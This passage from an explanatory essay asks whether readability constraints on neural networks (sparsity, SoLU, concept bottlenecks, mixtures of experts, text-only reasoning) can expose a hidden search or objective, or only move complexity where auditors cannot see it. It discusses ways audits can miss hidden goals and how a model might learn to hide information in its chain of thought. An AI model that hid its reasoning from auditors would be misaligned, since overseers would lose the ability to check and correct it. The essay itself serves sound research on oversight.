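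Pruning could also remove the search that an auditor wants to find. Suppose the warehouse robot's route module contains a habit of steering towards the charger and a search that takes over when something blocks the way. If the auditor prunes the module using only deliveries on clear routes, the smallest circuit will leave out the search, because the habit is enough for those deliveries. She would have to include blocked routes. She would also need cases where the module chooses different routes, because if it always chooses the same one, pruning can fix the activations for the others at their averages without changing the answer.

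The missing connections may be more useful to her than the circuits. If no chain of nonzero weights leads from the input for the charger's position to the route module's output, the module can't be using that input to steer towards the charger, whatever algorithm it runs. She can check this without choosing a task or relying on a pruning method. But the charger's position could still reach the module through another input, and the check doesn't show which of the remaining inputs the module uses as its goal.

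For large models, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model on only a narrow but important set of behaviours, such as deception or goal-seeking. This would take less computing power than explaining everything a model does. To study a hidden objective this way, though, developers would first have to collect examples in which the objective affects the computation. In the robot's training warehouse, every delivery looks correct, so nobody would know which examples to collect.

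## Does a readability constraint remove complexity or move it?

A network trained to be readable must still perform its task, so if the constraint covers only some of its values, training may move the hard part of the computation to the others, much as a concept bottleneck model leaks extra information through the decimals of its concept scores. An auditor could then read a simple circuit correctly and miss a search running beside it. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in connection with superposition, which lets a layer store more features than it has dimensions.

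### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer in the warehouse robot has only two numbers to represent three features: a parcel, a forklift and an open door. Each feature has a direction, drawn as an arrow of length 1, and the three arrows point 120 degrees apart. The layer adds the arrows for whichever features are present.

The next layer reads a feature by multiplying the sum by that feature's arrow, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the products. An arrow gives 1 when read against itself and −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, when read against either of the others. The −0.5 is a false reading, called interference. When only one feature is present, a function called ReLU removes the interference by turning negative numbers into zero and leaving positive ones unchanged.

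| Present | Readings for parcel, forklift, door | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Parcel and forklift | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With two features present, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. With all three, the arrows cancel and the next layer sees nothing.

The alternative is to give two features perpendicular arrows, which never interfere, and ignore the third. The better choice depends on how often the features occur. If each is present with probability p, independently of the others, the average squared errors are:

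$$\text{overlapping: } \tfrac{3}{2}p^2 + \tfrac{3}{2}p^3 \qquad\qquad \text{ignoring one: } p(1-p)$$

The second figure assumes that the network always outputs p for the feature it ignores. The two figures are equal when p is one third. When p is 1%, the error from overlapping is about 65 times smaller, because rare features hardly ever occur together.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that networks learn such arrangements in training without being instructed to. They trained small networks to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it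 stored all five as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

Larger layers have room for far more features, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Language also has many rare features. Elhage and colleagues use themselves as an example. Their names probably make up much less than one in a million tokens, yet language models have learned about some of them. *Toy Models of Superposition* therefore expects that removing superposition from a model with a fixed number of neurons would greatly reduce performance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis.

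### An activation function for readable neurons

Three months before the toy models appeared, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, had described an attempt to press features into single neurons. They changed the function that each feedforward layer applies to its neurons' inputs:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

Here x is the list of inputs to all the neurons in the layer. As in the router of a mixture of experts, softmax turns the list into shares that add up to 1, giving larger inputs much larger shares. Multiplying each input by its share lets strong neurons suppress weak ones. For example, the list (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature concentrated in one neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), keeps nearly all its strength, while a feature spread over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its strength in each.

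On its own, this change made neurons look much more readable, but the models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. The researchers then restored the performance by adding a LayerNorm directly after the new function. A LayerNorm is a standard step that rescales a list of activations to a fixed overall size. Across models of up to 50 billion parameters, the remaining difference in performance from ordinary models was equivalent to changing model size by at most about 5%.

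To measure readability, researchers looked at about 20 passages of text on which a neuron responded strongly. They had a minute or two to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest responses, and they didn't know which model the neuron came from. With the new function and LayerNorm, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to about 60% in models with 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest model, which had 64 layers. A 16-layer model with the LayerNorm but not the new function scored about halfway between the original and modified models, so the function doesn't explain the whole increase.

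LayerNorm can undo SoLU's suppression of features spread across several neurons. Suppose a layer has eight neurons, with one feature concentrated in a single neuron at strength 4 and another spread over four neurons at strength 1 each. After SoLU, the first feature peaks at about 3.5 and the second at about 0.18, so anyone looking for strong responses would notice only the first. But if the features occur on different inputs, LayerNorm then scales both sets of activations to the same overall size, and the next layer can use the spread feature just as well.

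The researchers suspected that features were being "smuggled" through in this way. One of them sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Many more of its weak responses were unrelated to those words after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and he knew which passages were which, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it fits well with the performance results, because the lost performance returned along with a route for superposition. The researchers still considered the design an improvement because they could understand many more features, including some in the first feedforward layer, where they had made almost no progress before. But they warned that the remaining features might be harder to study than before, and that someone who looked only at the readable values could wrongly believe they had seen everything.

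### When the readability score becomes a target

The same researchers later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about their score. They had hoped that a neuron with one clear meaning when it responds strongly would usually have one meaning overall. Further experiments made this seem less likely, especially when a network is designed to make the strong responses clear.

Any practical readability score measures only part of a network, such as its strongest activations, its number of connections or the accuracy of its labels. Training can improve the score by making the computation simpler or by shifting complexity to a part that the score doesn't measure. Shifting complexity may reduce performance less, because the network can still compute everything it did before. This can happen without the network trying to deceive anyone. Gradient descent follows whichever change lowers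 the combined error, and the score contributes the same amount to that error whether the complexity was removed or moved.

For example, the robot's engineers might penalise the route module for every active neuron, but not the perception module. If the perception module then starts to compute the route and passes it on nearly complete, the route module will score very well, but the robot will be just as hard to understand.

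Researchers can cause the same problem without training on the score. If they try twenty designs and keep the one whose neurons look most readable, they may select the design that is best at moving complexity to where the score doesn't measure it. A score is more trustworthy when researchers haven't used it to train the model or choose the design. Predicting failures on new kinds of input, as Gao and colleagues did with their bracket counter, is a good check of this kind.

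### Cases where the tangle shrank

A network can be readable without hiding complexity elsewhere. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained small networks to recover features that had been mixed together into 64 numbers. There were 512 possible features, with about eight present at a time, and each network had 1,024 neurons. The researchers counted a neuron as monosemantic if more than 99.9% of its total response to the individual features came from one of them.

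Networks trained with different step sizes reached the same error but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In the network trained with the largest steps, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one such neuron each, and five more had two. Neurons in the other networks mixed features far more. A network can therefore end up unreadable because of how it was trained, even when the task doesn't require it.

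Jermyn and colleagues then found a more reliable way to get the readable solution. They started every neuron with a bias of about −1, so that faint signals would not activate it. At first no neuron activated, which would have stopped training, so they let the biases shrink slowly toward zero until the neurons began to respond. The networks became highly monosemantic at every step size they tried, with about the same error as before.

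The complexity could have moved into the 65 polysemantic neurons that remained. Jermyn and colleagues split the network into neurons with negative biases, which were mostly monosemantic, and neurons with positive biases, which were mostly polysemantic, and studied the output of each group. The polysemantic group did a very simple computation, raising every feature's output slightly in proportion to the feature's strength. This helps because monosemantic neurons filter out faint signals as probable interference, although some of them are real. A proportional correction computed from 64 numbers has at most 64 independent parts, so more neurons would add nothing, which explains the size of the group. The researchers couldn't explain the one extra neuron.

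This is the clearest case in which pressure for readability did more than hide the difficult part, but the 64 inputs were still in superposition, and the network could separate them cleanly because it had twice as many neurons as features. When a typical input contained about 128 features, twice the number of input values, almost no monosemantic neurons remained.

Complexity can also fall because the network does less. Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition from their toy models by penalising the total activation of the hidden layer, but the error rose. They interpret the penalty as deleting features below a certain level of importance. If those included a planner's features, the penalty would actually prevent hidden search, but the network would also lose the abilities the planner provided.

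### Superposition inside experts

*Toy Models of Superposition* also predicted that a mixture of experts should have less superposition. Rare features can share neurons because most of them are absent at any moment. For the same reason, a mixture of experts can instead keep separate neurons for rare situations and run them only when needed.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this with toy networks that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. One network was dense, and the others divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network stored the most features per dimension. As the number of experts increased, the number of features per dimension fell towards one, where no overlap is needed. Features assigned to different experts could not interfere with each other.

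Some of this improvement came from storing fewer features. In a smaller example with six dimensions in total, the dense network represented ten features and the mixture represented eight. The dense networks' error was also about 0.03 to 0.08 lower, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

Some of the complexity also moves into the router. The same activation can represent a parcel in one expert and a forklift in another, so a reader has to know which expert ran to interpret it. That is a fairly good trade for an auditor, since the router's choice is easy to record. But Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" in a weaker sense than Jermyn and colleagues do. They apply it to features that overlap less, even if each one is still spread over several neurons.

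Their results also weaken one reason for optimism. In the dense toy models, small changes in how rare or important a feature was could make the network switch abruptly between not representing it, overlapping it with others and giving it its own dimension. Elhage and colleagues took these sharp boundaries as a sign that superposition could disappear completely under the right conditions. Chaudhari and colleagues mostly saw gradual changes in models with several experts, so there may be no clear point at which an engineer could say that the overlap has gone.

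*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that, in real language models, a probe reading a single neuron inside an expert could often detect a concept almost as well as a probe reading many neurons, while single neurons in dense models did much worse. This suggests that the experts' own neurons are less tangled, but it leaves open whether the residual stream, which all the experts share, is any easier to read.

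### Could a whole search be spread thinly?

The networks discussed so far mostly store features and read them back. A hidden search would also have to compute with them. Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can do this in a simple case, calculating the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. The obvious method would need 200, with one neuron for each feature's positive values and another for its negative values. Each neuron served one feature when the features were common and several when they were very rare. Even with neurons shared this way, the network gave useful approximations.

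*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) worked out how far this could go. Its basic task is to report, for every pair of features, whether both are present. A robot might need this to combine "forklift ahead" with "corridor leads to the bay". With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, and the obvious method uses one neuron per pair.

The construction connects every neuron to a random selection of features and makes it respond when at least two of them are present. A neuron connected to A, B, C and D responds to A and B together, but also to C and D, so its response alone doesn't show which pair is present. To check for A and B, the next layer averages all the neurons connected to both. If A and B are present, all of these neurons respond. If only C and D are present, few of them respond, because most are not connected to both C and D. The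 average distinguishes the two cases as long as only a few features are present at once.

The number of neurons this takes grows far more slowly than the number of pairs. When the m input features are themselves in superposition, Hänni and colleagues put this number at about m^(2/3) in their summary and about √m in one of their theorems, ignoring logarithmic factors. Those factors matter at realistic sizes. In the proof for inputs without superposition, the neuron count includes the eighth power of a logarithm. For 1,000 features, that factor is over five million, ten times the number of neurons the obvious method needs. The result guarantees savings only for much larger problems, though real networks may need fewer neurons than the proof allows for.

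For deeper computations, Hänni and colleagues add layers that clean up the accumulated interference. They conclude that a network with d neurons per layer can imitate a circuit about d^1.5 values wide, again leaving out logarithmic factors, if few of the circuit's values are active at once. With 10,000 neurons per layer, the circuit could be a million values wide. It could consist of 10,000 separate small networks, each 100 values wide, provided almost all of them were inactive on any given input. Only 100 such networks would fit if each value needed its own neuron.

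One of those small networks could be a planner that becomes active only when a corridor is blocked. No neuron would belong only to the planner, and deleting any single neuron would barely affect it. Its connections would also be hard to follow because each neuron contributes to different features in different contexts. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes this as a major obstacle to reading a network's weights directly.

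The requirement that few values be active limits which searches could hide in superposition. In the proofs, the bound on the error grows at least with the square of the number of features present at once. A search that compares 1,000 routes at once needs many active values and would suffer badly from interference. A search that extends one or two routes at a time would work much better in superposition, but it needs more sequential steps, so it runs into the limits on depth. An architecture that limits both depth and the number of active values therefore makes both kinds of hidden search harder, even if it doesn't rule them out.

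There are also absolute limits on how thinly a network can spread a computation, and Adler and Shavit (2024) claim to have proved the first of them in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. Gradient descent may also never find a construction that works in theory. Hänni and colleagues offer some evidence that it could, by proving that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already contains the answer for every pair of features in a form that a simple probe can read. This makes the construction more plausible in trained networks, but it also means that an auditor's probe can find a combination of features that the network has never learned to use.

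### Testing what is left over

The way Jermyn and colleagues divided their network suggests a "remainder test" for whether a readability constraint has removed complexity or moved it. The auditor first lists the activity that her readable account covers. Everything else that can affect the output is the remainder, including weak activations, unlabelled directions, the router's choices, any layer that the constraint didn't touch, and the connections that researchers drop to simplify a sparse circuit.

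She then deletes the remainder, for instance by fixing it at its average, and measures how much worse the network gets. Loss alone can make the damage look small, so it helps to convert the result into model size. In the SoLU experiments, a change of about 0.01 in a loss of roughly 2 corresponded to 5% of a model's size. If deleting the remainder makes a readable 10-billion-parameter model perform like a 6-billion-parameter one, the account left out much of the model's computation.

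If performance holds, the account covers what the network needs for those inputs. The researcher should also compare the network with an ordinary one, because the constraint may have removed an ability along with the complexity. If performance falls, she can try to explain the remainder, as Jermyn and colleagues did with their 65 neurons. The remainder counts as displaced complexity only if it affects performance and she can't explain it.

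For SoLU, the test would set the weak activations to zero before the LayerNorm can enlarge them. The models trained without the LayerNorm performed like models 30 to 50% smaller, which gives a rough idea of what to expect. They can't replace the test, because they learned to work without the LayerNorm from the start.

As with pruning, the auditor has to include blocked routes in the test, because a search that rarely runs may not affect ordinary deliveries. If the intact robot finds a way around the block and the reduced one gets stuck, something in the remainder was handling detours, and she should look for the search there.

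## What does the added structure cost in performance?

Without the LayerNorm that let superposition back in, the SoLU models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. A developer could also measure this kind of disadvantage in computing power, memory, data or accuracy, and it can look small by one measure and very large by another.

### What to hold equal

Researchers usually compare two designs at equal loss (prediction error), equal training compute, equal compute per answer, or an equal number of weights. The choice matters a lot for mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights on each token. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens times the number of weights that act on each one. The standard mixture that Wang and colleagues trained for comparison with EMO has 14 billion weights, but only about 1 billion act on any token. After 130 billion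 tokens, it averaged 60.1% on nine multiple-choice tests, while a dense model with 1 billion weights scored 54.1%. The mixture did much better with about the same compute, but it takes up about 14 times as much memory. A dense model that filled the same memory would use about 14 times the compute per token and might well beat the mixture.

Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, compared mixture and dense models with equal total weights, training compute and data. They found that a mixture can still outperform a dense model if the share of active weights is in the right range. A mixture that uses a fifth of its weights on each token also uses about a fifth of the compute per token, so it has to process about five times as many tokens to use the same total compute. Li and colleagues kept the data equal by letting the mixture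 reuse its training text.

Comparing networks at equal loss is the most useful way to test whether structure prevents search, because it rules out networks that are too weak to search. A company deciding what to build will care more about compute and memory.

### Why weight-sparse networks are so expensive

Gao and colleagues report that weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones to train and run at equal loss. If a dense model cost $10 million to train, a sparse model of the same ability would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion.

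The performance loss looks much smaller when only nonzero weights are counted, because a wider network with no more nonzero weights has more places to put them and predicts code better. However, current hardware also spends time processing the zeros.

Modern AI chips multiply matrices in blocks. The chip copies a block of neighbouring numbers into fast memory, and circuits called Tensor Cores multiply the whole block together. On the H100, a widely used chip, Tensor Cores perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the general-purpose circuits. In a weight-sparse network, the few nonzero weights are scattered through each matrix, so if the chip treats the matrix as dense, nearly all its multiplications involve a zero. If it instead picks out the nonzero weights one by one, it can't use the Tensor Cores.

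Based on arithmetic speed alone, the general-purpose circuits should be faster once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that they are faster only below 1%, presumably because fetching scattered numbers is also slow.

Sparse weights could speed up only two of the three calculations that training requires for each layer: the output and the error passed back to the layer below. The third, the update for every weight, still means multiplying two dense matrices, because the software needs all the updates before it can select which weights to keep. If the three calculations take equally long on a dense network, even perfect sparse software would make training at most three times faster.

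The training method also adds overhead. The software stores running averages of past updates for every weight, including the zeros, and discarding most of these averages hurt training. Many neurons also stop responding, which wastes compute. Gao and colleagues think such problems can be solved. For example, changing slowly from dense to sparse would take a massive amount of extra compute in a large model, but in some experiments a much faster change reached a similar final loss. They also say they chose quick experiments over efficient code.

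Better software would not fully close the efficiency gap between sparse and dense networks. A chip designed for sparse networks might have to send any weight to any arithmetic unit, and the wiring for this takes up space that a dense chip can use for more arithmetic. Gao and colleagues therefore consider it impossible for weight-sparse networks of this kind to match the hardware efficiency of dense ones, and think they are unlikely to reach the level of the most capable models. They hope instead to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Longer training improved the networks' predictions but generally made their circuits larger, so it won't necessarily help.

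### Paying for named concepts

How much accuracy a concept bottleneck loses depends mostly on whether its list of concepts is complete. In the cartoon-robot experiments by Skirzyński and colleagues, an unrestricted network sorted 88% of the robots correctly, compared with 84.5% for a standard concept bottleneck model with every relevant concept on its list. The bottleneck model's accuracy rose to 92.0% when the researchers corrected its concepts, and to 91.8% when they corrected at most one concept per robot.

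These corrections were perfect, but real ones wouldn't be. A simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time raised accuracy to 88.6% by checking at most one concept per robot. When the expert checked every uncertain concept, accuracy was only 86.0%, because the mistakes added up. The corrected model also gets human help that the unrestricted network doesn't, so the comparison is fair only if someone will do the checking in practice.

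With the incomplete list described earlier, which left out some foot shapes, perfect corrections raised accuracy only from 77.6% to 85.7%.

Ordinary concept bottlenecks can seem to avoid this cost. Almudévar and colleagues deliberately left relevant concepts off the list for five sets of pictures, and the standard models still matched unrestricted networks to within about two points. They could do this because the missing information leaked through the concept values. The researchers then applied their penalty on extra information at its strictest setting:

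- On bird species, accuracy fell to 73.5%, compared with 77.4% for an unrestricted network.
- On MPI3D, a set of pictures in which the task was to name an object's shape, accuracy fell from 100% to 24.9%. The listed concepts reveal very little about shape, so nearly all of the original accuracy had depended on the leak.
- On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 70.5%, compared with 72.1% for an unrestricted network.

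On CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, but it also barely reduced leakage. The standard model's values removed 18.5% of the uncertainty about the missing concepts, and the strictest model's values still removed 17.6%. A small loss of accuracy may therefore mean only that the interface still leaks. Almudévar and colleagues regard lower accuracy as evidence that the model relies less on unnamed information, not as a defect. The warehouse robot would lose performance in the same way if its list of positions left out wet patches on the floor, because a route module behind a strict interface couldn't avoid them.

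### What grouping experts by subject costs

EMO, whose experts specialise by subject, seems to perform slightly worse than a standard mixture of experts, although Wang and colleagues say that it matches one. In their own results, EMO scored lower in four of the five sets of tests, by between 0.8 points on the multiple-choice tests (63.1% against 63.9%) and 1.9 points on school maths problems (12.0% against 13.9%). It scored 0.4 points higher on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. Averaged over all five, it was about one point behind.

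Chance could explain differences this small in a single pair of models. However, in an earlier pair trained on 130 billion tokens, EMO also scored lower on the same four sets of tests, and its average over all five was 0.7 points lower. A drop of about one point is therefore more likely than no drop.

At equal memory, the structure becomes an advantage. Wang and colleagues kept only 32 or 8 of EMO's 128 experts for a given subject, and the smaller models performed as well as or better than models of the same size trained from scratch. This could save memory for a company that needs a model for only one subject, but someone would first have to train the full model.

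### When modules save data

Modular networks may also need less training data if the task divides into parts. Suppose a network has to learn a score that is the sum of separate contributions from ten inputs, each with ten possible values. A table of every combination would need 10 billion entries, but ten modules that each handle one input have only 100 contributions to learn. An eleventh input would multiply the size of the table by ten but add only ten contributions. An ordinary network generalises from its examples, so it wouldn't need nearly 10 billion of them, but it has to learn that the inputs act separately.

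*Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024) connects such savings to scaling laws, the regular relationships between a network's performance and its size, data and compute. How much a real network saves depends on whether its modules match the parts of the task. The networks Mittal and colleagues trained were poor at finding such a match on their own.

In a Sudoku experiment by Skirzyński and colleagues, the added structure matched the task well. The models classified pictures of completed boards as valid or invalid. They could pass uncertain boards to a person, but had to be right on 99% of those they classified. An unrestricted network could classify only 2.6% of the boards on these terms. A concept bottleneck model that checked the 27 rows, columns and blocks separately could classify 79.8% without any help. With blurrier pictures, the figures were 4.3% and 58.8%.

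The modular design had a big advantage in this comparison because it learned from 27 labels for every board as well as the final answer. The experiment used 1,000 boards, and an unrestricted network might catch up if it trained on more. Skirzyński and colleagues expect similar benefits in tasks such as checking forms, where a valid result requires many separate conditions to hold. They warn, however, that their simplified tasks may overstate the savings. Planning a route is much harder to divide, since whether one turn is good depends on the turns that follow.

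### What developers give up by keeping text

Developers also give up performance by relying on the written chain of thought, a structure they already have, if an unreadable channel would work better. In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) pass the top layer's activations back to the bottom layer along with each chosen token. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens and compared them with standard models of the same size.

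The extra channel adds less than 1% to the compute for each token the model writes. Training takes more compute because the software processes some of the text two or three times. The strongest run trained on 400 billion tokens but used as much compute as ordinary training on 600 billion. After further training to follow instructions, the resulting model solved 73.1% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. A standard model trained on 400 billion tokens solved 68.4%, and one trained on a trillion solved 70.1%. The new model also beat the trillion-token model on a harder maths test and one of two coding tests.

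Over all four tests, the lead is about 3.3 points at equal data. None of the standard models used exactly the same amount of compute, so the lead at equal compute can only be estimated roughly. If scores rise steadily with each doubling of data, a standard model trained on 600 billion tokens would be about 2.2 points behind. These scores depend on processing each prompt twice. With prompts processed once, the estimated lead at equal compute falls below one point.

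These gains are modest, but a developer could get them without much disruption, because training can start from an ordinary, partly trained model and the software that runs the finished model needs few changes. Before instruction training, the model also often reached its answers with less written reasoning when its prompt contained no worked examples. This effect was weaker after instruction training. Shorter reasoning saves money on every answer but leaves less text for an auditor to read.

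Sheffield and colleagues single out this design as especially concerning because hidden computation can continue through the whole text.

The benefit for larger models is unclear. Reinforcement learning could be harder with this design, because the software would have to recreate the hidden values one token at a time or approximate them. Wang, Cai and colleagues found that three passes gave a close approximation, but they haven't tested this approximation in reinforcement learning. The evidence for similar designs is thinner. Researchers tested one, but not on free-form answers, and tested another only on artificial tasks and on GSM8K after extra training on maths. Outsiders can't calculate how much Astra gained from the reported looping.

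A company that sells only readable models might try to get some of the benefit of an unreadable model by training the readable ones on its outputs. Sheffield and colleagues warn that the readable models could then pick up abilities they would not have developed themselves, perhaps including how to hide information in their chain of thought.

### Which costs could engineers remove?

The table lists the main results. "B" stands for billion and "T" for trillion.

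| Design | Model | Held equal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | loss | 100 to 1,000 times the compute of a dense model |
| Standard mixture of experts | 14B weights, 1B active | active weights, 130B tokens | 60.1%, dense model 54.1% (multiple choice) |
| EMO | 14B weights, 1B active | architecture, 1T tokens | 63.1%, standard mixture 63.9% (multiple choice) |
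| Concept bottleneck, complete list | image classifier | task | 84.5%, or 92.0% with corrections; unrestricted 88% |
| Concept bottleneck, incomplete list | image classifier | task | 77.6%, or 85.7% with corrections; unrestricted 88% |
| Strict bottleneck, birds | image classifier | task | 73.5%, unrestricted 77.4% |
| Strict bottleneck, MPI3D | image classifier | task | 24.9%, unrestricted 100% |
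| Concept bottleneck, Sudoku | image classifier | boards, 99% accuracy target | judged 79.8% of boards, unrestricted 2.6% |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | 1B weights | 400B tokens (but 1.5 times the compute) | 73.1%, standard model 68.4% (GSM8K) |

Much of the performance loss from weight sparsity is an engineering problem, and the rest comes mainly from the physical layout of chips. Sparse networks show little sign of lacking a particular ability. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense networks have trouble with largely the same tokens, overlapping about as much as two dense networks trained from different random starting weights. But very few tokens of Python code are likely to need planning, so a missing planner could easily go unnoticed.

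A strict bottleneck lowers accuracy by blocking information its concepts don't cover, and engineers can recover that accuracy only by adding the missing concepts. EMO's small drop in performance may have a similar cause, since during training a token can't use an expert outside its document's pool, even if that expert would be useful. Keeping text as the only channel between passes rules out some efficient computations. A model can partly compensate by writing more, which takes time and money.

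Preventing search should also reduce performance wherever search is useful. In the earlier toy-model example, forbidding search removed 25 bits of optimization per situation. Better hardware wouldn't restore them, although more training could partly replace them with tuning. So if a structured network performs as well as an ordinary one on a task where search helps, it has probably learned to search too, or has found a good substitute.

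None of these experiments measured this loss in performance. Researchers could measure it by training a structured network and an ordinary one until both solve the same number of Sokoban levels where the obvious route works, then testing both on levels where that route is blocked. If the structured network does worse only on the blocked levels, and further training doesn't close the gap, the structure has probably made planning harder to learn or carry out.
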